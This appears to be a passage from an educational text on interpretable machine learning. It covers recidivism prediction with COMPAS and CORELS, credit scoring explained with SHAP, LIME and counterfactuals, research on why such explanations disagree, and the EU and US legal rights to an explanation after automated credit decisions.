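In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that an even simpler model, a weighted sum of age and number of prior convictions, did almost as well as COMPAS with its 137 input variables. They also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted as accurately as COMPAS from short descriptions of defendants. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) obtained nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets, so the second result has not held up as a general claim about human judgement. A 2014 study cited by Abrahamson gives some support to the finding about simple models. In that study, four facts about a person's age, sex and arrests predicted as well as COMPAS.

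Rudin, who helped design CORELS, has a general explanation for such results. It relies on the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on a dataset. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes, because whether someone faces a new charge depends partly on events that no file could contain. Any model that uses only those records must be wrong about one of them. This limits how accurate the best model can be, and many different models may come close to the limit. A finite set of records is not enough to determine which of them is best. Rudin argues that if the set of models is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough to read.

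A large set of good models probably includes a simple one, but they could all be complicated. Rudin presents her argument as a hypothesis, and she assumes that the good models differ enough for simple functions to approximate some of them. The argument is most convincing when the inputs are already meaningful, as age and prior offences are, and when chance plays a large part in the outcome. With less chance and more data, a complicated pattern may be real and worth detecting, which could explain why tabular foundation models beat readable ones on many benchmarks. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can require a very large search.

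A defendant's prediction can depend on which model from the Rashomon set is used. In seven of the ten training runs, CORELS produced the list above or an equivalent one. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Whether a 24-year-old with two prior offences is predicted to face a new charge therefore depends on which tenth of the records the researchers held back. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage because experts can choose whichever good model they find easiest to understand, though a defendant could reasonably want to know who chose the model and why.

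*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the entire Rashomon set, meaning every rule list within a chosen margin of the best, instead of a single best list. In principle, the search only has to keep every partial list that could still lead to a list in this set. A court could then check whether all the lists in the set make the same prediction about a defendant, and treat the prediction as weak if they do not.

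### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin sees little reason to keep a black box and add an explanation if a good transparent model exists. Her main argument is that a readable explanation that always gives the same answer as the black box could replace it, while one that sometimes gives a different answer is wrong about the black box in those cases. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a defendant usually has no way of knowing whether it is wrong in her case.

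The dilemma applies to any simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but it does not rule out smaller claims that are exactly true. In the loan example, the second bank could rerun its network and truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with a lower debt ratio. This statement covers only one change to one application, so it would not replace the network. Rudin also objects to such statements, because several changes might each reverse the decision and the bank does not know which would be easiest for the applicant.

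An explanation can also produce all the right answers for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Its reporters fitted a model to COMPAS scores, using race, age and criminal history as inputs. Race still made a difference after the model accounted for the other two, so they concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that their model was linear and COMPAS appears not to be.

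An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a secret rule gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 4 points to everyone else. An investigator who sees only the scores of three defendants fits a linear formula to them: 8 points, minus a tenth of the person's age, plus 2 if the person is in group A.

| Defendant | Secret rule | Investigator's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, group A | 8 | 8 − 2 + 2 = 8 |
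| Aged 60, group A | 4 | 8 − 6 + 2 = 4 |
| Aged 40, group B | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

The formula matches every score, yet it adds 2 points for group membership, which the secret rule does not use. A straight line cannot reproduce the sudden drop at 25, so the group term makes up the difference. The investigator could discover the mistake by asking for the score of a 20-year-old in group B, which is 8 under the rule and 6 under the formula. Outsiders cannot test COMPAS this way. They do not know whether it uses race directly, and ProPublica's model could not settle the question. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often, and this finding does not depend on the model. Northpointe disputes the analysis, but Angelino and colleagues found the same difference in the same records.

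Some of Rudin's objections apply however good the explanation is. If officials mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out, whereas anyone who reads the three CORELS rules can see what they omit.

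### Fleisher's defence of inexact explanations

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that post-hoc explanations use different calculations from the black box and sometimes give different results. He argues that they can still be useful, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the forces between molecules, but it still predicts pressure well under many conditions and helps students understand gases better.

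Fleisher applies this idea to LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most. The sum ignores minor influences and large changes to the input, which Fleisher considers useful simplifications because they draw attention to the few factors that matter near the case in question. In his example, a classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. LIME exposed this fault even though the classifier did not itself work by computing the weighted sum.

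This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy ruins an explanation, but a much weaker defence of explaining COMPAS. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails because they can measure real gases. Engineers can likewise check a LIME explanation by running the classifier on new pictures, but LIME needs access to the black box to produce an explanation at all. Fleisher says post-hoc explanations should meet the same standards of evidence as scientific models, and concedes that many may not yet, partly because different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered.

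Whether a rough explanation is enough also depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults can use one as a lead to investigate, but a person who has lost a loan or her liberty needs the actual reason. Fleisher himself says that a justification must be true of the decision it is meant to justify. A difference between gases and courts also favours Rudin, because physicists cannot replace a gas with a simpler one, but a court can replace COMPAS with a short list of rules. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use the readable model where it is about as accurate, so he and Rudin disagree mainly about cases where it is less accurate.

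### Should the law require transparent models?

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The first proposal would probably have kept COMPAS out of Broward County. Under the second, the county would have learned that the secret score it was paying for was no more accurate than a model with three rules.

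The obvious objection is that a company can charge for each secret score, but hardly for a list that fits on a card. Rudin admits she sees no business model for such a list, and suggests that governments pay a lump sum for a model and then publish it. She also accepts that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where their work would benefit the public. Companies sometimes also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin answers that a system people can game probably measures the wrong thing. Secrecy offers little protection in this case anyway, because defendants cannot change their age or past offences, and some COMPAS answers depend on what they choose to say in an interview.

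Transparent models also take more work. Their designers must know the field, and finding a good model can be computationally hard. Many organisations have nobody trained to build one. Rudin thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm a flawed decision can do, and that it can bring benefits that justify it. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by using readable models to find errors in the data.

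The ban would be hard to enforce. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best under its penalty, but no method can search every kind of transparent model, so a regulator could prove that an equally good one exists only by producing it. Angelino and colleagues could do that because ProPublica had obtained and published the records. Regulators would also have to define "equally well" and say where a model must meet that standard. A list that matches COMPAS in Florida may not match it in Wisconsin, where nobody had yet checked COMPAS itself against local data when the court ruled on Loomis's appeal.

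A state could start more simply by refusing to buy COMPAS or any other score whose formula the seller will not publish. Publication would not prevent mistakes. Officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a fully published score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases. But a defendant who has the formula can check the calculation. The choice is harder when a black box is somewhat more accurate than a model people can read. Rudin's ban would then not apply, and legislators would have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a readable model. Under her reporting rule, they would at least know how many more errors the readable model makes.

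## Credit scoring with complex models and Shapley-value explanations

In 2018, FICO challenged researchers to predict which homeowners would fall behind on a loan, and to explain the predictions. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their house. Each application had 23 input variables from credit-bureau files, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Borrowers counted as having fallen behind if they were at least 90 days late with a payment at any time in the first two years. About half of them had, apparently because the data cover only high-risk borrowers.

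Accounts of the contest's purpose differ. When FICO announced the winners, it said the goal was models that were both accurate and explainable. Rudin entered the contest with a team from Duke University. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary of *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, she and Joanna Radin write that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by building a readable model. The Duke team's entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), records that FICO asked for explanations of the whole model and of single predictions, but did not clearly ask for a model that people could read. Chen and colleagues suspected that they had served FICO's customers better than they had served FICO, which might prefer to keep its formula secret.

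IBM won with a model of two rules, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) puts its accuracy at 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges were data scientists who saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed the other 30%. This test favours models that are simulatable in Lipton's sense, because anyone can apply two rules quickly, but it is less useful for judging explanations of complex models. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that the task does not require good explanations, and the judges could also draw on their own knowledge of lending.

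### A boosted model and a readable one

XGBoost is the obvious black box for such data. Like the pneumonia model, it adds up many small trees built by boosting, but an XGBoost tree can use several variables. One tree might first split applicants by whether they have missed payments, then split only those who have by their debts, so that the effect of debt depends on missed payments. With hundreds of such trees, a lender has no single curve for debt to draw or correct.

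The Duke team sorted the 23 variables into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a points table that gives a probability of default, and the model combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum. One group contains only the external risk estimate, a summary score that is higher for safer borrowers.

| External risk estimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +0.782 |
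| Below 71 | +0.748 |
| Below 76 | +0.595 |
| Below 81 | +0.768 |
| Any value on record | −1.094 |

An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets every condition and gets 1.799 points. After adding a constant, the model converts this to a risk of 81.9%. An estimate of 72 gets 0.269 points. The training program cannot give negative points for the first four conditions, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. FICO had asked for one-way effects like this on several variables.

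*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the Duke model with others, testing each on ten different tenths of the data. The last column shows each method's accuracy when its inputs were cut into ranges, as they are in the Duke model.

| Model | Original inputs | Inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | – | 73.8% |
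| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |

The differences in the last column are under one percentage point, while each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one tenth of the data to another. Preparing the inputs well mattered more than choosing among these methods. The comparison predates tabular foundation models, which might do better, but on this evidence a lender has no reason to prefer the black box for these data. A lender with richer data or a stronger model might have a reason to, and would then need some other way to explain its decisions.

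### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The most common choice is SHAP, which produces an attribution, a list of numbers giving each input variable's share of one prediction. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players in a cooperative game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the rule to predictions in 2017. In SHAP, the players are the input variables, and the result to divide is the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

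In an invented example, a model with two variables predicts a default risk of 0.70 for an applicant with a low income and several missed payments. The average prediction is 0.20, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.50 between the two variables. The calculation also uses two other averages. The average prediction is 0.30 if we keep the applicant's income and let missed payments vary, and 0.40 if we keep her missed payments and let income vary.

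SHAP then introduces her two values one at a time and records how much each one changes the average. The size of each change can depend on which value comes first, so SHAP takes the mean over both orders.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
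| Mean | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Income receives 0.20 and missed payments 0.30, which add up to 0.50. For any number of variables *d*, the credit to variable *j* is

credit(*j*) = sum over every set *J* of other variables of [ |*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ v(*J* and *j*) − v(*J*) ].

Here v(*J*) is the average prediction when the variables in *J* are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary, and |*J*| is the number of variables in *J*. The last bracket is the change in that average when *j* is added to *J*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in *J* come before *j*. With two variables, each of the two orderings counts for half. FICO's 23 variables form 8.4 million sets, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample of them. A faster method gives exact results for tree models.

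SHAP divides any effect that variables have only in combination among those variables. The low income alone adds 0.10 to the average and the missed payments alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.50. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, and the final list doesn't show that any of it came from the combination.

### What "average" means

Someone has to decide which values a variable may take when it varies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. One option is to draw values for missed payments at random from all applicants. Another is to draw them only from applicants with the same income as the one being scored. The two options are guaranteed to give the same result only if the variables are independent.

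Suppose a model doesn't use income and predicts a risk of 0.50 for people with missed payments and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have missed payments, so the average prediction is 0.30. Three-quarters of low-income applicants have missed payments, so their average is 0.40. Consider a low-income applicant with missed payments. If the Shapley calculation fills in unknown features using all applicants, it attributes 0.20 to missed payments and nothing to income. If it uses only applicants who share the known features, it attributes 0.15 to missed payments and 0.05 to income, even though the model doesn't use income.

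The first option suits someone who wants to know what the model computes. But it tests the model on people who may not exist, such as one with a tiny income and a very large mortgage, and the model may behave oddly on such cases because its training data contained none. The second option keeps to realistic people and can reveal when one variable stands in for another. The bank must also choose the group that supplies the average. Comparing an applicant with everyone who applied answers a different question from comparing her with those who got a loan, which is Miller's point about foils.

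### An attribution is not an effect

An attribution of "income: 0.20" does not mean that a higher income would lower the estimate by 0.20. The three models in the table all predict 0.70 for the applicant, have an average prediction of 0.20, and give her the same attribution. In the last column, other applicants' incomes replace hers while her missed payments stay the same.

| Model | Average with her income | Average with her missed payments | Change in estimate, on average |
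|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | falls by 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | falls by 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.75 | rises by 0.05 |

The earlier example used model A. Under model C, a more typical income would slightly increase her estimated risk, even though SHAP lists her income as a reason for the high estimate. She cannot tell from the attribution which of the three models the bank uses.

These are changes in the model's output, and they don't show whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay, which is a causal question. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Existing credit notices already cause similar confusion. Chen and colleagues describe a customer who might be praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five accounts,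 and who could not tell whether to open another.

### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the application to describe how quickly the estimate changes near the applicant's values. The result depends on a hidden choice of how near the copies must be. Suppose a model's estimate jumps when debt passes 50% of the credit limit but otherwise doesn't change with debt, and the applicant is at 55%. Debt appears not to matter if LIME uses copies within two points of 55%, but appears to matter a great deal if it uses copies within ten points.

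A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have produced a different decision, such as "You would have received the loan with debt at 45% of your limit." *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* applies this method to FICO's data. Ideally, the program finds the smallest change that would alter the decision, but most programs stop at a fairly small one, with no guarantee that it is the smallest.

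### How often explanations disagree

These methods often rank the variables differently because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey report that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between pairs of explanations for the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

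It is hard to say which method is right with real data. Katakam (2026) therefore generated artificial data from known formulas in *AGOP-IxG* and calculated the correct importance of each variable in each case. When the formula was a simple weighted sum, the correlation with the correct rankings was 0.70 for LIME and 0.64 for SHAP. When variables acted in combination, it fell to 0.23 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. In that test, SHAP assigned about half of the total importance to the 14 of 20 variables that had no effect on the outcome.

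Katakam had an interest in finding the other methods weak, having proposed a rival that reached 0.53 on the same task. The test may also be unfair to all the methods, because the neural network got every training case right but only 84% of new ones, so it had probably memorised some noise. An attribution that credits an irrelevant variable could therefore be faithful to the network but wrong about the formula behind the data.

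Changing the model also changes the explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared pairs of models' SHAP rankings on cases where all five models made the same prediction. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In a dataset about who earns a high income, XGBoost's main reasons were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would notice a problem only in the logistic regression's list.

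The models were only roughly equal in accuracy, at 79% for logistic regression and about 82% for the trees. Part of the 0.26 gap in the SHAP results may also come from the software, since the study used one SHAP program for trees and another for logistic regression. With LIME, which treats both kinds of model alike, the gap was only 0.08. Thackshanaramana thinks LIME hides real differences because it fits a weighted sum to every model.

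Even so, we should expect the main finding when the Rashomon set is large. Two models can reach the same answer by different calculations, and each attribution may be faithful to its own model. An applicant who learns that her income counted against her has learned about her bank's model, but another bank's equally good model might refuse her for a different reason.

### When an explanation rules something out

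In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026, revised 30 November) ask what a recipient can safely conclude from an explanation. They start from the set *F* of all the models she thinks the bank might be using. Once she learns her prediction, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one, which leaves the set *F*-predict. Once she receives the explanation, she can also discard every model that would have produced a different explanation for her, which leaves the smaller set *F*-explain.

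Almost any explanation lets her discard some models, so Günther and colleagues require more of an *informative* one. Suppose she draws a number of other applicants at random and lists every pattern of predictions that the models in *F*-predict could give them, then does the same for *F*-explain. The explanation is informative if, for some number of applicants, there is a nonzero probability that the second list is shorter. This means the explanation must rule out at least one way the model might have treated other people.

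Decision trees show why the stricter test is needed. A tree's predictions change in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the bank reports a slope of zero, the applicant can rule out trees that have a step at exactly her values. But moving that step slightly to one side gives a tree that fits the report and leaves the predictions for everyone else in the group unchanged.

The table gives the main results. An *anchor* is a rule that the applicant meets, together with the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as she does.

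| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Slope (gradient) | any differentiable function | a function with a limited slope that changes at a limited rate |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
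| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | – | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |

To see why SHAP fails, suppose the applicant's income is exactly €31,250 and her missed payments are also measured in euros. SHAP's calculation uses the overall average prediction and the predictions for imagined people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can have separate predictions for incomes between €31,249 and €31,251, and for a similarly narrow range around her missed payments, chosen to produce attributions of 0.20 and 0.30. It can also isolate each of the other applicants in a small range of values and give them any prediction. Her attribution is therefore compatible with any treatment of the other applicants by the bank.

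If the applicant knows that the tree has only one split, an explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to missed payments is very useful. The split must be on missed payments, so she can rule out any model that treats two people with identical payment records differently. Deeper trees leave more possibilities open, but a tree with a known maximum depth can produce only a limited number of different predictions, so some applicants in a large enough group must receive the same one.

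Slopes and counterfactuals both fail because they describe the model only locally. Predicted risk might fall steadily as income rises, apart from ripples too small to notice. If the ripples are steep enough, the slope at any one income can be positive or negative. A counterfactual with debt at 45% shows that the bank would approve that one application, but the bank might still refuse the same applicant at 44%. If 45% is guaranteed to be the nearest approval, the applicant also learns that any smaller change would lead to refusal.

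The result even covers additive models built from trees of any depth. For those, SHAP gives exactly the difference between the height of each variable's curve at the applicant's value and the curve's average height. But if the curve can jump anywhere, its height may be quite different at a value one euro higher or lower. Doctors could check the pneumonia model because they saw the whole curves. Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations can remain uninformative.

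An earlier impossibility result supports the same general conclusion. According to Günther and colleagues, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes some disagreement unavoidable. Models A, B and C illustrate the narrower version because the same attribution is compatible with opposite answers to a simple question about income.

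### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers explanations of single predictions from tables of data, not from images or text. The main results assume that inputs vary continuously, but many applicants have exactly the same number of late payments. The results also concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty. Training rarely produces a model that treats one exact income as a special case, so an attribution may still be good evidence about what the model probably does. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research. For now, the theorem shows that a recipient who knows nothing about the model's complexity has no guarantee that her conclusions are correct, but not that they will usually be wrong.

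An explanation counts as informative if it excludes even a single pattern, so an informative explanation can still be nearly useless. XGBoost's default settings produce 100 trees of up to six levels each, which are equivalent to one tree of up to 600 levels. SHAP is therefore informative for someone who knows this depth limit, but the proof relies on groups of more than 2^600 applicants, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

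All this applies to honest lenders who calculate their explanations exactly. Lenders can also manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless.

To make explanations informative, a lender would have to add a guarantee about the model. It could certify the maximum depth of a tree, or how quickly the slopes can change around the applicant's values. For a counterfactual, it could prove that no smaller change would work, or report the new estimate with a limit on how fast estimates can change. In the loan example, the neural network's ceiling for approval was an 8% chance of default. Suppose the estimate would be 6% if the applicant's debt were 45% of her limit, and the bank guarantees that one point of debt never changes the estimate by more than half a point. She can be sure of approval anywhere from 42% to 48%, other things being equal.

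Duke's entry contains something close to an anchor without exceptions. For one applicant, the program reports that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is below 63 and whose revolving debt is above 73% of the limit. The next applicant could still be an exception. Anyone can check whether that is possible by reading the Duke model's points tables, but with a black box the lender would need a proof. Günther and colleagues suspect that only models that are already simple can have useful explanations of this kind for everyone.

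### Where rough explanations help

Developers can use these methods with much less risk, because they can test whatever an explanation suggests. If SHAP attributes a refusal mostly to the application date, a developer can change the date and rerun the model. If the model now approves the application, she can look for a fault in the data. A misleading attribution wastes an hour of her time, and she can keep using whichever method finds the most faults.

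The methods also seem to agree more about which variables matter overall. Katakam averaged attributions over many people in two real datasets, one of them about credit card default, then replaced the variables each method ranked highest with their average values and retrained the models. The models lost about the same accuracy whichever method had chosen the variables. The choice of method probably matters little for a first look at what a model relies on.

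Approval from experts is weaker evidence because it measures whether an explanation is plausible, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. Arya and colleagues describe a company that used AI to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The company's experts found about 80% of one method's explanations for wrongly sorted complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME.

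Their example from a semiconductor factory is more convincing. A neural network predicted the quality of chips during etching, and the researchers used it to train a small decision tree that the engineers could read. The tree relied mainly on certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. Nobody had to assume that the network's predictions really depended on these variables, or that the variables caused differences in quality. An engineer began to control some of them more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

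## The right to an explanation after a credit refusal

A developer can test an explanation by rerunning the model, but a refused applicant usually can't, because the lender controls the model. EU law gives applicants some help. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, ruled that people have a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them.

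### A refused phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, rated her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more than it already had.

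The company had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain facts about her social and demographic background. It had also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. On that information, the operator had no reason to refuse her. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that the company had already explained enough. CK sued again, and a court in Vienna had to decide what else the company must tell her.

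The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. A clerk using the points table in the loan example could show an applicant roughly the same information. The expert also thought CK should see a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the formula. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

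### What the company has to explain

Lawyers had long argued about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in its preamble, while Article 15 requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU read the two together and held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

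The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet's account was simple but didn't seem to match the assessment the operator had relied on. The CJEU held that the company must explain any difference between the two.

A company cannot comply by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. It must still explain the decision if its model is complicated. The bank with the large neural network could not just print the network's internal numbers, or refuse to explain because nobody can follow them. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU did not say which changes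 a company has to report, or how many.

The court also did not make the expert's list compulsory or require that CK be able to check the explanation herself. She can check her own data under a separate right of access. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that member states may not decide this in advance. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation against the secret formula, which nobody did in Eric Loomis's case.

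### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. After a lender refused a woman a loan based on information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the right did not apply to it because credit agencies supply a number and leave the decision to the lender.

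The German court that heard her case saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision when it plays a determining role in granting credit. The case easily met that condition, because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The ruling's effect is less clear when a loan officer regularly overrules the score.

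Other laws don't require the decision to be fully automated.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision has a significant effect | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied; usually also human review and a chance to contest |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (from November 2026) | Checking a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a chance to respond; a review |
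| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with a significant adverse effect relies on a listed high-risk system, such as credit scoring | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit by any method | The principal reasons |

The Consumer Credit Directive should help applicants even when a loan officer makes the final decision, because it only requires that the assessment involve automated processing. It is less certain whether applicants can already use Article 86 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act on remedies, so the postponement may not apply to it.

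American law covers the most refusals but requires the least explanation. A lender must give its reasons but doesn't have to explain how it combined them. Arunkumar (2026) notes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that, according to the official guidance on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

### Two ways to respond to a refusal

Most XAI methods are poorly suited to helping people contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* by distinguishing recourse from contestability. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she probably would not have repaid the loan, and needs to know what would let her both get the next one and repay it. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that it was wrong. "You would have received the loan with debt at 45% of your limit" is useful for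 recourse but doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender by its own aims. Suppose it wants to lend to people who will repay, and has decided to accept anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. They distinguish four kinds of error, ranked from the strongest grounds for a challenge to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
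| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not use |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justify a loan | Errors in the recorded data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about someone with similar data | Counterfactuals; anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | LIME |

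Only the top two levels concern the decision about the applicant. The bottom two give the lender little reason to change that decision, because almost every model makes mistakes about some people.

### Why a strange explanation proves little

An explanation can reveal an error without showing that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset and found that it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, and two nearly identical requests should get the same answer, so at least one of the tree's answers must be wrong. But the lender could reply that it should have refused both requests.

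The researchers deliberately made this example extreme by choosing the refused applicant who was closest to approval and letting the tree grow without a depth limit. The tree correctly classified about 68% of the applicants in the test data, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%.

Their general argument doesn't depend on such a poor model. In the table below, adapted from their counterexamples, the lender again accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. The applicants differ in only one characteristic, and more of it always makes repayment more likely.

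| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Yes |
| B | 26% | 52% | Lend | No |
| C | 60% | 80% | Lend | Yes |
| D | 65% | 70% | Lend | Yes |

A counterfactual might show applicant A that the lender would have approved her if she had been like B. She could reasonably object that she and B are almost the same, but the lender's mistake was approving B. Near C and D, LIME would show that the characteristic lowers the estimated chance of repayment, although it actually makes people more likely to repay. The model's risk estimates are wrong there, but both decisions are right.

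The argument is weaker for anchors, which are rules giving the facts that were enough for the model's decision. An applicant might compare an anchor with a rule of her own, such as "anyone with large savings should get a loan." If her rule has no exceptions and she has large savings, then the refusal was wrong, and she doesn't need the anchor to prove it. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this problem only because the person in it doesn't meet the rule's condition. In practice, most rules of this kind have exceptions. For example, heavy debts can outweigh savings.

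### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could show the decision itself to be wrong. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make either way, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong, depending on the right answer, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

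The disagreement between models shows that the lender's method is unreliable for her, but not that her refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If the right answer is to refuse, the lender's model got it right, even though many others would not have. The unreliability is still a good reason to have a person look at the case, and a 24-year-old with two prior offences could make the same kind of argument from the CORELS rule lists. Agreement is less informative, because 100 models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

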